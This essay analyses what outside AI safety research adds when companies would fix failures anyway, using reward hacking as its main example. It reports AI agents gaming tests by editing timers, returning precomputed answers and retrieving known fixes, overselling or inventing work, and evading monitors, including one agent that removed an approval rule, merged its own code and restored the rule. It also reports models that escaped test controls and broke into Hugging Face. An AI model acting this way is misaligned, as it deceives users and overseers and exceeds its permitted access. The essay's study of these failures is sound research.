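# What AI safety research is worth when companies would eventually have paid for it anyway

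## What does it mean that a company would have done the work anyway?

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing harm or acting against the wishes of the people who build and use them. Much of it happens inside the companies that sell AI, and some happens at universities and nonprofits, often with philanthropic money. The two groups sometimes work on the same failures. For example, a coding assistant that fakes its results is a safety problem because it misleads the people who rely on it. It is also a bad product, so its maker has a reason to fix it without outside help. Commercially motivated safety work is work a company would fund for profit because a failure harms its product, training, reputation or legal position. A donor or researcher who takes on such work may add less than first appears. How much less depends on what the company would otherwise have done, and when.

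### Reward hacking in a coding task

The main example is reward hacking, which arises from how developers train language models. After teaching a model to predict text, they put it through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. A training environment consists of a task and the program or model that scores attempts at it. In a coding environment, the task might be to speed up a slow program, and the scorer might time the old and new versions and award points for the difference.

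The score only stands in for what the developer wants. The forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* calls the score the proxy and what the developer wants the goal. Reward hacking means doing well on the proxy in a way the task's designer did not intend, usually at the expense of the goal.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives a composite example based on patterns that recurred across many test runs. An AI agent, meaning a model that can run commands and edit files, has to make a matrix-multiplication program four times faster. A separate script runs the program ten times and takes the median time. The agent edits that script, cutting the ten runs to two and adding 50 milliseconds to the time recorded for the original program. It makes only a superficial change to the program itself. The measured speed-up is then 5.1 times, of which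 4.7 came from the edits to the script. If the old and new programs both really took 12.5 milliseconds, for example, the added 50 would raise the old program's recorded time to 62.5, and the new one would appear five times faster.

Models do this in practice. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which the nonprofit evaluator asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast program for a graphics chip (GPU). The model's code found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed and returned it. The code also disabled the synchronisation step that the timer needs to measure real running time, so the program seemed to finish almost instantly. When METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

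Newer models have found neater ways to get around timers. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that the model, when told to speed up the training of another model, moved the computation into a function outside the timed section, so the timer measured only a lookup. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for GPU code, also records agents that bypassed the timing mechanism.

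These cases come from tests, and METR points out that a model earns no reward for a high score on a test. The cheating is evidence of what was rewarded earlier, in training. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how a successful cheat raises the model's score during training, which then strengthens the tendency to cheat. Thaman compared two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that share an architecture and the same initial training. The one that then learned mainly from worked examples cheated in 0.6% of runs, compared with 13.9% for the one that learned through RL. All of their training after the initial stage differed, so the comparison can't show that RL caused the whole gap, but the difference is in the direction Rogero's account would predict.

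Reward hacking harms the customer first. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, from the team that runs a benchmark called GSO, describes AI models' attempts to speed up real software libraries. A Gemini model made one library faster by deleting the code that let users save certain objects to disk. A Claude model wrote code to check whether a list of row numbers was consecutive, but the code looked at only the first, middle and last numbers. A request for rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4 passes that check, so the user gets rows 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead. Both changes passed the benchmark's tests.

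The same behaviour also harms the developer, because it spoils training. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six hacks that appeared while a model was learning to write fast GPU routines. In one, the model called the existing routine it was supposed to replace. In another, it wrote a new routine and never used it. If the scorer accepts such answers, the developer spends computing time teaching the model to cheat. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company threw away three days of RL on Mythos Preview after the model began to address notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned and to pile up caveats to game a reward for honesty. Anthropic also suspects that flawed environments contributed to incidents in 2026 in which its models entered outside computer systems. Fortune (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI introduced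 new monitoring after those incidents.

Cheating also makes a developer's measurements unreliable. When the GSO team penalised hacks in its rankings, o3 fell from second place to sixth.

### Four meanings of "anyway"

So companies have their own reasons to work on reward hacking. The value that outside work adds is its counterfactual value, the difference between what happens with the work and what would have happened without it. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours used to explain the idea with the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon had turned down the job, someone else would probably have taken it and saved most of the same patients. If the replacement would have saved 95 of them, the surgeon's counterfactual value is five lives.

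The difference can also be negative. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* describes a hypothetical bystander who pushes paramedics aside and revives an injured person, but damages their spine in the process. The person would have recovered fully if the paramedics had treated them.

In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours gave its own argument about replaceability less weight than before, partly because a skilled job often stays empty when the best candidate declines it. The assumption that a company would have done the work needs the same care. Someone who says that a company would have fixed a failure anyway may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

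The weakest version of the claim is that the company would have fixed the problem eventually. The forum post on deliberate reward hacking gives good grounds for this, because the behaviour makes models less usable and slows the growth of RL, so companies have a strong incentive to deal with it. But the incentive doesn't guarantee that they will succeed or determine when. METR noted in June 2025 that models from several developers still cheated despite the incentive, and inferred that the problem may not be easy to solve. Fifteen months later, Rogero wrote that the field had yet to find a fix that was robust to rapidly growing capabilities.

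A stronger claim is that the company would have fixed the problem just as soon. 80,000 Hours suggests that in crowded fields, someone else would probably have done the same work "anyway soon afterwards", which still leaves a delay. The lead time is how much earlier a fix arrives because of a given piece of work. If a company adopts an outside researcher's published method for stopping timer tampering in March, and its own engineers would have developed the fix in September, the lead time is six months. The researcher gets credit for the protection during those six months but not after September, when the company would have had the fix anyway.

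Even if the company would have fixed the problem anyway, it might not have fixed it as well. One engineer might deal with the timer problem by running a monitor during training and lowering the score whenever it catches the model editing the timer. Another might move the timer to a place the model cannot write to. METR warns that the first approach also rewards cheating too subtle for the monitor to catch, and suggests that repairing the scorer would be more robust, though harder. Since either fix might stop the complaints, a company with a deadline could reasonably pick the easier one. The forum post gives this as a reason for outside researchers to develop and test better fixes.

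Finally, "anyway" may mean that the company would have shared the fix. But it could solve the problem quickly and thoroughly and still keep the method to itself. Its competitors' models would then go on editing timers, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, might do the same. Companies do publish some of what they learn. Anthropic has described in outline how it reviews its training environments, but working code would be more useful to a small developer.

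A person can accept the first of these claims about nearly every commercial failure and reject the other three. If all four were true, a fix developed outside the company would itself add nothing.

Even an early fix may displace other work. Displacement is the share of outside effort that is offset when companies do less of the same work. Suppose a foundation pays for ten months of a researcher's time on timer tampering, and a company responds by cutting its own staff's work on the problem by six months. Displacement is then 60%, and the problem gets four extra months of work. The staff who moved may be doing something valuable elsewhere, or they may be making the model more capable.

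We can compare fixes that reach different companies at different times by counting developer-months. A developer-month is one month in which one leading developer's models have the fix. If outside work brings a fix to one developer six months early and to another three months early, it has produced nine developer-months. Developer-months don't measure how well a fix works, so nine developer-months of a fix that only hides a model's cheating could be worth less than one of a fix that prevents it.

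### Failures that prompt a fix and failures that do not

All four claims assume that the company knows it has something to fix. A visible failure is misbehaviour that comes to light through ordinary use, testing or development. For example, a customer who was promised a program five times faster will complain if it runs at the old speed. An invisible failure is misbehaviour that existing checks miss, so no complaint or test score prompts a fix. The code that returned the wrong rows is a small example, since it goes wrong only on unusual requests.

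Such cases are fairly common in the GSO team's data, where 18% of attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests. Another AI model classified the attempts, and the team tuned it by checking hundreds of its classifications by hand, so the figure depends on how the team distinguished hacks from clever shortcuts.

A company can fix a failure only if someone notices it, which depends on who is looking and with what tools. Sakana AI built an agent to speed up GPU code, and its evaluation accepted any program whose output matched that of a reference program. One of the agent's programs did no computation and instead reused memory in which the reference program had left the answer. According to the forum post, Sakana did not detect this, and independent researchers found it only after the company had released the agent and its code.

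Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, draws a related distinction between whole problems. Company leaders and policymakers can see and understand a legible problem, so they are unlikely to deploy an AI while it remains unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure or in a common blind spot, so they may deploy the AI anyway. Reward hacking is now a legible problem, but many individual hacks are still invisible. A company can therefore spend heavily on reward hacking, in good faith, and put nearly all of the money into the hacks it can see.

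That makes it important to know how well a method transfers, meaning how far a method built and tested on visible failures also reduces or reveals invisible ones. A detector developed on timer edits would transfer well if it also flagged the deleted save function, rather than only changes to timing code.

### Whose choice is at stake

The counterfactual also depends on who is deciding. A philanthropic funder could spend its money on many problems, and has to ask what would happen without the grant. Another funder might pay for the project. The researchers might switch to studying an AI failure that no company cares about, which could be better. Starting a project may also prevent someone else from setting up a better version of it, as 80,000 Hours notes.

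An outside researcher decides how to spend time rather than money. Many of the most informative experiments need large-scale RL, which the forum post describes as difficult for anyone outside a frontier company. So the researcher sometimes has to choose between a small version of an experiment that a company could run properly and a different experiment. But an independent researcher is usually free to publish and has no product to ship.

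For a safety-minded employee at an AI company, "the company would have done it anyway" means that a colleague or another applicant would have done it. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* takes the strict view that a person whose replacement would have done the role equally well has no counterfactual impact. On that view, an engineer adds nothing by repairing training environments exactly as the next engineer would have, however useful the repairs are. The engineer might still make a difference by doing the job unusually well, or by using it to do something the next person would not have. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a journalist who spends a tenth of their time on important subjects that others in the job would ignore. At an AI company, the equivalent might be arguing for a slower and sounder fix, or getting permission to publish it.

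Whoever does it, safety research could add value in four ways even if the company would eventually have acted. It could get a fix to the leading companies sooner, make that fix available to smaller and open-weight developers, and lead companies to choose a better fix than they otherwise would have. It could also produce tools that carry over to invisible failures.

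## Which failures do AI companies already pay to fix?

If cheating models cost companies money, the companies should be spending money to stop them. Anthropic and OpenAI both published long accounts of such work in August 2026. Each had given up training time because of reward hacking or related behaviour, so their accounts are good evidence for the weakest claim, that companies would deal with the problem eventually. The accounts are weaker evidence that companies would have dealt with it just as soon.

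### Rollbacks, freezes and pauses in 2026

Anthropic has been building tools to catch bad habits that models learn in RL since Claude Sonnet 3.7, a 2025 model whose reward hacking the company noticed only late in training. The tools began as a few classifiers, which sort behaviour into categories, and grew into an automated review of every environment before and during training. In February 2026, engineers lost three days of Mythos Preview training when they went back to a copy of the model saved before it began reward hacking. They also changed the environments to keep the model from learning the same habits again.

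By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its review system could vet them, and a person had to judge each one the system flagged. The company also found that, in a fraction of its runs, it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought, which is the written reasoning a model produces as it works. Training on this reasoning may teach the model to hide what it is doing.

In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the software that runs them, and every repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to training. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. The problems included reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings, but Anthropic doesn't say how many environments had each problem.

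More work followed in the summer, after Anthropic's models had entered real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company disclosed three such cases on 30 July, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another on 4 August. Anthropic then paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to detect attempts to break out of them. Most RL had resumed by the end of August.

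OpenAI had a more serious incident in July, when its models got past the controls that kept them off the internet during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names attempts to cheat on the test as a main cause and also cites tasks that offered no safe way to give up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident came from those 198.

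OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in RL or in tests, and estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing that the training and tests require. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who estimate that computing for the investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million.

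Profit probably wasn't the only motive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, notes that both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a commercial reason to look careful. But more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had just signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow development, and some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. It's hard to tell from outside whether the companies were giving way to their staff's convictions or protecting their share price, since both motives may lead to the same behavior.

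### What the companies fixed before the harm became public

Anthropic carried out its rollback and freeze months before the July disclosures, without a public scandal to prompt it. The faults were spoiling its own training, and it went looking for them. This is the best evidence that a developer will pay to fix reward hacking without outside help. But after the company had been building monitoring tools for more than a year, over a tenth of the environments still had problems.

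Anthropic's work after the incidents mostly covered places where it had not been looking closely. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it had only reviewed a sample of the records afterwards. Tests run by outside partners were the biggest gap. Anthropic found its own three cases in a search it began only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

The contrast between products and internal tests was sharper at OpenAI. The company already monitored the chain of thought in many of its largest RL runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but it did not run those monitors on the tests that led to the break-in. The models in those tests also lacked the protections that customers get. OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more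 than 100-fold. So OpenAI was already using a large part of the remedy in the product it sold.

OpenAI was also slow to act on what its own people saw. In late May, an internal team noticed unauthorised internet access and messages between agents. In early July, the security team responded to an outage the agents had caused, but the people leading the response did not understand what the messages meant, and testing resumed. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before a security alert led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

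Neither company gives enough detail to calculate what share of the problem it fixed before the summer, and both were describing their own conduct when they had reason to stress how careful they had been. Still, it is fairly clear that they dealt with faults that damaged training or products before they dealt with faults in internal tests that could hurt someone else.

OpenAI describes some of the later work as an acceleration of alignment training already under way. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company also stressed that its new measures were part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the breach. If that is right, OpenAI would have done much of this work anyway, but later. An outside researcher who had persuaded the company in May to monitor its internal tests could then have helped by getting the monitoring started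 sooner, even though the company already had the monitors.

The extra work has not fully solved the problem. Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer than necessary. In a September assessment of the incidents, Anthropic reported that biased reasoning, one of the faults behind them, had declined across its production models, perhaps because of better environments. But its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Researchers also disagree about whether repairing environments can be enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing and that slowing down should be predictable and verifiable rather than ad hoc.

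### How much reward hacking remains

Several groups measured cheating by AI models in the summer of 2026. Their figures differ widely because the groups counted different things, and newer versions of the models they tested have since come out.

METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours, beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably, when it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It had detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had tested with the same software.

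*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes tests by the coding company Cursor on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that asks models to fix bugs people have already fixed in real software. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max and judged that in 63% of the successful ones, the model had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web, rather than working it out. When Cursor blocked access to the web and the software's later history, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

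Retrieved fixes made up about 55 of Opus's 87.1 percentage points, but its score fell by only 14 points when it could no longer look them up. It could apparently have solved most of those bugs on its own. A customer with the same bug might also be happy with a fix from the web, so this kind of cheating ruins a benchmark but doesn't necessarily make customers complain.

AISI studied a more worrying kind, in which models taking cybersecurity tests broke the rules or went outside the systems they were supposed to attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined tried this at least sometimes. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats these as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed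 some cases. Asking the models about their cheating was little help, since they described it as wrong less than half the time.

The best evidence from ordinary use is *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), by the research organisation Transluce. It drew on 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from Transluce's own work. An AI judge looked for overselling, which means giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence supports, and monitor evasion, which means weakening a check on the work without permission. Of the public sessions, 1.8% contained severe overselling and 1.9% severe monitor evasion. In one case an agent removed the rule that another person must approve changes, merged its own work into the main version of the software, and then put the rule back.

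A single user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, perhaps because that user had written unusually explicit rules for the agents to break. So the 1.9% may not hold for other groups of users. It could also be too low, because many sessions had no review process to evade and the judge counted a case as severe only if the record proved it.

If more capable models cheat more, companies would have to keep improving their defences just to stay level. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. On a second benchmark, Jain found that blocking access to known fixes lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by only 0.3 points, but lowered Opus 4.7's by 4.3 and Opus 4.8's by 9.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost 3.8 points and GPT-5.5 lost 3.4, so the newer model did no worse. Rogero cites ImpossibleBench, on which more capable models generally cheated more, though Claude models were an exception. On SpecBench,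 more capable models hacked less.

AISI saw no clear trend with capability either, and concluded that a developer's training methods matter a good deal. That seems the most natural explanation for the conflicting results, since the direction of the trend varies by developer as well as by test. It also means that companies have some control over how often their models cheat. Even if that rate stayed constant, the harm could grow, because more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to catch and do more damage.

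### Where the profit motive runs out

Companies spend heavily on fixing reward hacking, but a lot of it remains. This may be partly because the problem is hard. But in some cases, a company would also gain too little from a fix to pay for it, even if society as a whole would gain a great deal.

A company may not pay for safety research when much of the benefit would go to its rivals. Suppose that a better way of auditing environments would cost $10 million to develop and would save each of four developers $6 million. Together they would gain $24 million, but none of them would recover the cost alone. If the method saved one developer $12 million, that developer would pay for it, but would still have little reason to share it with the other three. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that safety research can also make models more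 capable, in which case publishing it may put a company at a disadvantage. OpenAI nevertheless published enough about the Hugging Face incident for Anthropic to simulate parts of it, although Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public.

Companies also have less commercial reason to fix failures that customers can't detect. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes models that skip the difficult parts of a long task and then report that they have finished. The post is based mostly on one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on harder and longer tasks than most people give them. It gives about a 70% chance that this behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year, because it makes the models less useful for commercial work. But it says similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks that even experts struggle to check.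 The post excludes public relations and outside pressure from its definition of commercial incentives, so it may understate what a company worried about its reputation would do.

In one of Transluce's examples, an agent was supposed to ask a user sixteen questions and record the answers for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned blanks, so the agent invented the user's decisions and saved them. The user caught this easily because they had never seen any questions. Someone who receives a long analysis of an unfamiliar subject has no such easy way to spot gaps. If the people or models that score answers in training can't spot them either, training may reward work for looking complete.

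A fall in complaints can therefore be misleading. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI detected and reported it, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more serious problems. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. A company that mainly tracks complaints and test scores would see the same fall as a success.

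Finally, the harm may fall on people who are neither customers nor shareholders. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident did not affect its customers' data or disrupt its products. It harmed another company, which had to find the intrusion and respond to it. In a smaller incident at AISI, a model given an accidentally impossible task ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems. The attempt failed, but AISI's staff had to deal with the alert. They also check records by hand so that cheating doesn't inflate their published results.

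Economists call costs of this kind externalities. Publicity, lawsuits and regulation can turn them back into costs for the company that caused them, and something like that seems to have happened in August. But this works only if someone discovers the harm and traces it to the right model. Hugging Face had the skill to notice an intrusion and a public platform for announcing it. A small business with neither might never learn of an intrusion, and then the developer would face no pressure.

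Companies can also misjudge their own interests. Redwood Research raises this possibility, and the 2026 accounts contain likely examples. For instance, Anthropic kept training on environments that its own monitors had correctly flagged, which is unlikely to have benefited the company. Outside work could be useful in such cases even where the profit motive is strong, if the company listens.

### How the incentives have changed since 2024

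Delaney and colleagues tried to map these gaps before most of this happened. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, sorted them by subject, and asked whether reputation, regulation or usefulness to customers gave the companies a reason to do more.

Better use of human feedback in training accounted for 39% of the papers, and interpretability, which tries to work out what is going on inside a model, for another 24%. Work on making models robust to unusual inputs made up 13%, and safety evaluations 11%. Human feedback illustrates the usefulness motive. Researchers first developed training on human ratings as a safety technique, but it also made models more helpful, so companies had good reason to improve it.

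Delaney and colleagues expected incentives to stay weak in three areas with few or no papers. The first was model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misbehave to study them (1% of papers). The others were the safety of several AI systems interacting (none) and safety by design, which means building systems to be safe from the start, for instance with formal proofs (3%). They suggested these areas might progress slowly without money or effort from governments, philanthropists or universities.

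Two of those forecasts now look too pessimistic about the companies. OpenAI is building environments to teach its agents to distrust unauthorised instructions, after agents in the July incident took orders from one another. Anthropic has deliberately trained a model to hack its rewards to study the results. Neither company's August account describes comparable work on safety by design. The control of models that might be working against their developer was another area with no papers in 2024. Delaney and colleagues did not include it among the three lasting gaps, and they seem to have been right, since monitoring of this kind now uses a noticeable share of OpenAI's computing budget for the work being monitored.

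This comparison is limited because the 2024 study counted published papers, which may miss much of what companies do, and the 2026 examples show only that some work exists. Still, they suggest that the commercial motive for working on a problem can change within two years, and that a public failure can change it quickly. A funder who relied on the 2024 study today would probably overestimate how neglected multi-agent safety is, while relying on it in 2024 might have led them to pay for work that OpenAI turned out to need in July 2026.

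Sorted roughly by the strength of the commercial motive, the main types of problem compare as follows.

| Problem | Commercial motive | Who bears the cost | What companies had done by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments that reward cheating | Strong | The developer, through wasted training and worse models | Anthropic rolled back a run, froze changes and repaired flagged environments |
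| Coding agents that visibly fake or break work | Strong | Paying customers | OpenAI expanded scoring of how a model does a task as well as whether it finishes |
| Dangerous behaviour in internal tests | Moderate, and weaker before July 2026 | Mostly outsiders, until the harm becomes public | Both companies paused some training and extended their monitoring |
| Agents that follow unauthorised instructions from other agents | Moderate and growing | Customers and outsiders | OpenAI began building training environments for it after the July incident |
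| Overselling of work that is hard to check | Moderate to weak | Customers who may never find out | OpenAI began training its most capable models to be more honest about their work |
| Misbehaviour that escapes the developer's own monitors | Weak until someone discovers it | Anyone who relies on the model | Anthropic added tests for the behaviours that its earlier audits had missed |
| Methods that would mainly help other developers | Weak | Rivals and their users | Both companies published accounts of incidents and safeguards |
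| Safety by design | Weak | Nobody in particular yet | Neither company's August account includes it |

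## Why might outside work on these failures be worth nothing, or do harm?

The stronger a company's commercial motive to fix a failure, the less an outside researcher seems to add by working on it. A sceptic can go further and argue that such work adds nothing, or even does harm. The arguments for this view concern how companies set their budgets, how people react to warning signs, and what makes a company willing to release a model.

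### The budget argument

A company can spend its next dollar on safety or on making its models more capable. If it cares only about profit, it will choose whichever earns more. The first safety projects earn a lot because they fix the failures that waste the most training time or annoy the most customers. Later projects earn less, so the company keeps funding safety only until another dollar would earn at least as much in capabilities.

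Suppose a company could run six projects to repair its training environments, each costing $1 million. The best would save it $6 million, the next $5 million, and so on down to $1 million for the sixth. If $1 million spent on capabilities earns $2.5 million, the company will pay for the first four projects and leave the other two. Now a foundation pays a nonprofit to do two of those four and publish the results. The company no longer needs to do those two, and the fifth and sixth projects still return less than capabilities work, so it pays for two projects instead of four. The same four projects get done, and the company has an extra $2 million to spend on capabilities.

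The general relationship is:

net addition = outside effort × (1 − displacement)

Displacement in this example is 100%, so the net addition is zero. Displacement can also be negative. If a foundation funds 40 researcher-months of work on timer tampering, and companies build on it by adding 10 of their own, displacement is −25% and the net addition is 50 researcher-months.

Displacement can exceed 100% because several companies can use the same public result. Suppose an outside team spends 12 researcher-months on a method, and four companies each drop five months of similar work. Displacement is 167%, and total effort falls by eight months. But if each company would otherwise have built the same method separately, all four still have it and nobody is less safe. The formula can therefore make shared work look worse than it is.

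Outside work could do some harm if it saves companies money that they then spend on capabilities. The effect is similar when a talented researcher joins a company for less than it would have had to pay someone equally good. These sums are usually small compared with what companies spend on capabilities, but there may be exceptions. An outside method that halved the computing power OpenAI needs for monitoring would free a lot of computing power, unless OpenAI used the savings to monitor more.

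The budget argument applies only to work that resembles what companies would pay for. If the foundation had funded the fifth and sixth projects instead, all six would have gone ahead. The argument may also not apply to some work at the companies, because they may spend more on safety than profit requires. A researcher who cares about safety may also do the same job better than someone who only wants to improve the company's test scores. But a funder can't easily tell which projects a company would leave undone, and a public failure such as the Hugging Face incident can quickly change which projects those are.

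Companies may also leave worthwhile projects undone because their rivals would share the benefit. *Safety and performance with competing managers* models a group of developers, any of whom could cause a disaster that harms them all. Each has an incentive to leave the spending to the others, so together they spend too little on safety, even if only their own interests count. But companies may rely on a foundation's spending in the same way, so outside money might not increase the total even when safety is underfunded.

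The argument also assumes that companies know what safety work is worth to them, but they sometimes misjudge it. An outsider who showed that a particular hack was costing a company money could lead it to spend more on the problem.

### What public money does to private research

Since the 1950s, economists have studied the similar question of whether companies do less research of their own when a government pays for some. The best-known evidence that government money can fully replace companies' own spending comes from the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which requires large US federal agencies to set aside part of their research budgets for small firms. Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, found that these grants displaced the firms' own research spending dollar for dollar.

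Comparing firms with and without grants would have been misleading, because firms that already do a lot of research win more grants. Wallsten avoided this problem by using the size of each agency's programme budget. Agencies have to spend the whole budget, so firms that apply to an agency with more money tend to win more awards, largely regardless of how innovative they are.

The sample contained 513 firms involved in the programme in the early 1990s. Only the publicly traded ones had to disclose their research spending, so the main estimate comes from 81 observations. For each award, worth about $500,000, a firm cut its own research spending by about $530,000, which makes displacement about 106%. Wallsten's t-statistic of 2.3 implies a 95% range of roughly $80,000 to $980,000 for the cut, so displacement could be anywhere from about 16% to nearly 200%.

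In *The R&D Boondoggle*, Wallsten blames the way agencies chose projects. Under the programme's guidelines, officials were to look for technical merit and commercial potential, as a private investor would. They had little reason to take risks, because evaluators judged the programme by how many funded products reached the market. In 1992, government auditors asked whether the Department of Defense should put more emphasis on commercial success, since its projects reached the market less often than other agencies' projects. A safety funder who favours the proposals that AI companies seem most eager to use could make the same mistake.

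Other studies have reached different conclusions. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) reviewed 33 sets of results and found that 11 reported net displacement of private R&D. These included 9 of the 19 studies of individual firms or their laboratories and business units, but only 2 of the 14 studies of whole industries or countries. Isabel Busom's study of Spanish firms found full displacement in about 30% of them, while Tor Jakob Klette and Jarle Moen found little sign of it among high-technology firms in Norway.

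The industry and country studies may overstate how much private research public funding encourages. A scientific breakthrough can attract both public and private money to an industry, which makes it look as though the public money attracted the private money. Public funding can also push up researchers' pay, so companies may spend more without getting more research. Austan Goolsbee found that US government research spending raised the wages of scientists and engineers. If safety nonprofits and AI companies compete for the same few people, a new grant might mostly raise salaries or move a researcher from one employer to another.

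David and colleagues use a model much like the budget argument to explain why results differ. A firm ranks its possible projects by expected return and funds them until the next one would earn less than the money costs. But public research can change those returns, for instance by training the firm's staff or paying for equipment that makes later projects cheaper. In the earlier example, a free auditing tool might raise the fifth project's saving from $2 million to $3 million, and the company would then pay for that project too.

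Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, found strong evidence that public money can have this effect. They studied 26 industries in OECD countries over 23 years, and French firms from 1980 to 2015. Governments may choose to fund industries that are already growing, so they used changes in defence research budgets, which depend largely on events such as wars, elections and terrorist attacks. They predicted each industry's funding from its country's total defence research spending and a fixed industry share. When the total rises, the predicted increase is large for aerospace and almost nothing for textiles, whatever is happening in those industries.

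On average, a 10% increase in government-funded research raised private research by about 5%. In US aerospace, the estimates imply that $3.03 billion of defence research in 2002 led to another $1.95 billion of private research. That is a displacement of about −64%, so each public dollar led to $1.64 of research in total. The version that Moretti and colleagues published in 2025 puts the average increase at 5% to 6%. Private research also rose in the same industry in other countries.

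It's unclear how far these findings apply to AI safety. Wallsten studied firms that received cash, which they could easily use to replace their own spending. AI safety funders more often pay nonprofits or universities, so a company has to wait for results it can use before cutting its own work. That might make displacement slower and less complete than in Wallsten's study.

The defence results may be too hopeful for other reasons. Moretti and colleagues suggest that public money can draw in private money by covering fixed costs, spreading knowledge within an industry, or helping firms that can't borrow enough. Public knowledge about reward hacking could spread. But a company that can afford to pause its largest training run probably isn't neglecting environment audits because it can't borrow. Defence contracts can also signal that the government will buy the finished product, whereas safety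 grants don't.

A study of the US drug industry may be a closer match, because the public money went to universities and other nonprofit institutions. According to David and colleagues, Andrew Toole found that a 10% increase in the stock of public basic research raised drug companies' own research spending by about 5%, but only after six to eight years. AI models change too quickly for a safety funder to wait that long. The division of labour also differs. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how safety research is moving out of universities and into AI companies and well-funded nonprofits that can work faster. These groups are more likely than a university biology department to be working on the same problem as a company in their field.

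None of these studies gives a displacement rate for AI safety, but their estimates range from well below zero to around 100%, so it is hard to justify assuming full displacement in every case. The rate probably depends a lot on the project. Outside work is most likely to displace a company's own when it produces something the company was about to build, and least likely when it makes the company's next project cheaper or more useful.

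### The thermostat argument

Even if outside work adds to the total effort at first, the gain may not last. When AI systems misbehave in ways people notice, companies and governments worry more and put more effort into safety. Extra effort, including outside work, reduces the number of visible failures, so people worry less and the total effort falls again.

Suppose companies and regulators will tolerate four serious incidents a year, and companies do just enough safety work to keep the number there. An outside group develops a fix that cuts the number to two. With fewer incidents in the news, companies move staff to other work and legislators turn to other subjects. The number gradually climbs back to four. Nobody else would have developed the outside group's fix, but it had almost no effect in the long run.

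On this view, fixing visible failures could even do harm. Governments might agree to a treaty limiting dangerous AI development only after an alarming incident. If outside work prevents that incident without solving the deeper problem, governments may do nothing until an AI is powerful enough to cause an irreversible catastrophe. The harm may be small, though, because companies might have prevented the incident anyway. Leaving small failures unfixed could also prompt safety work that prevents a larger one.

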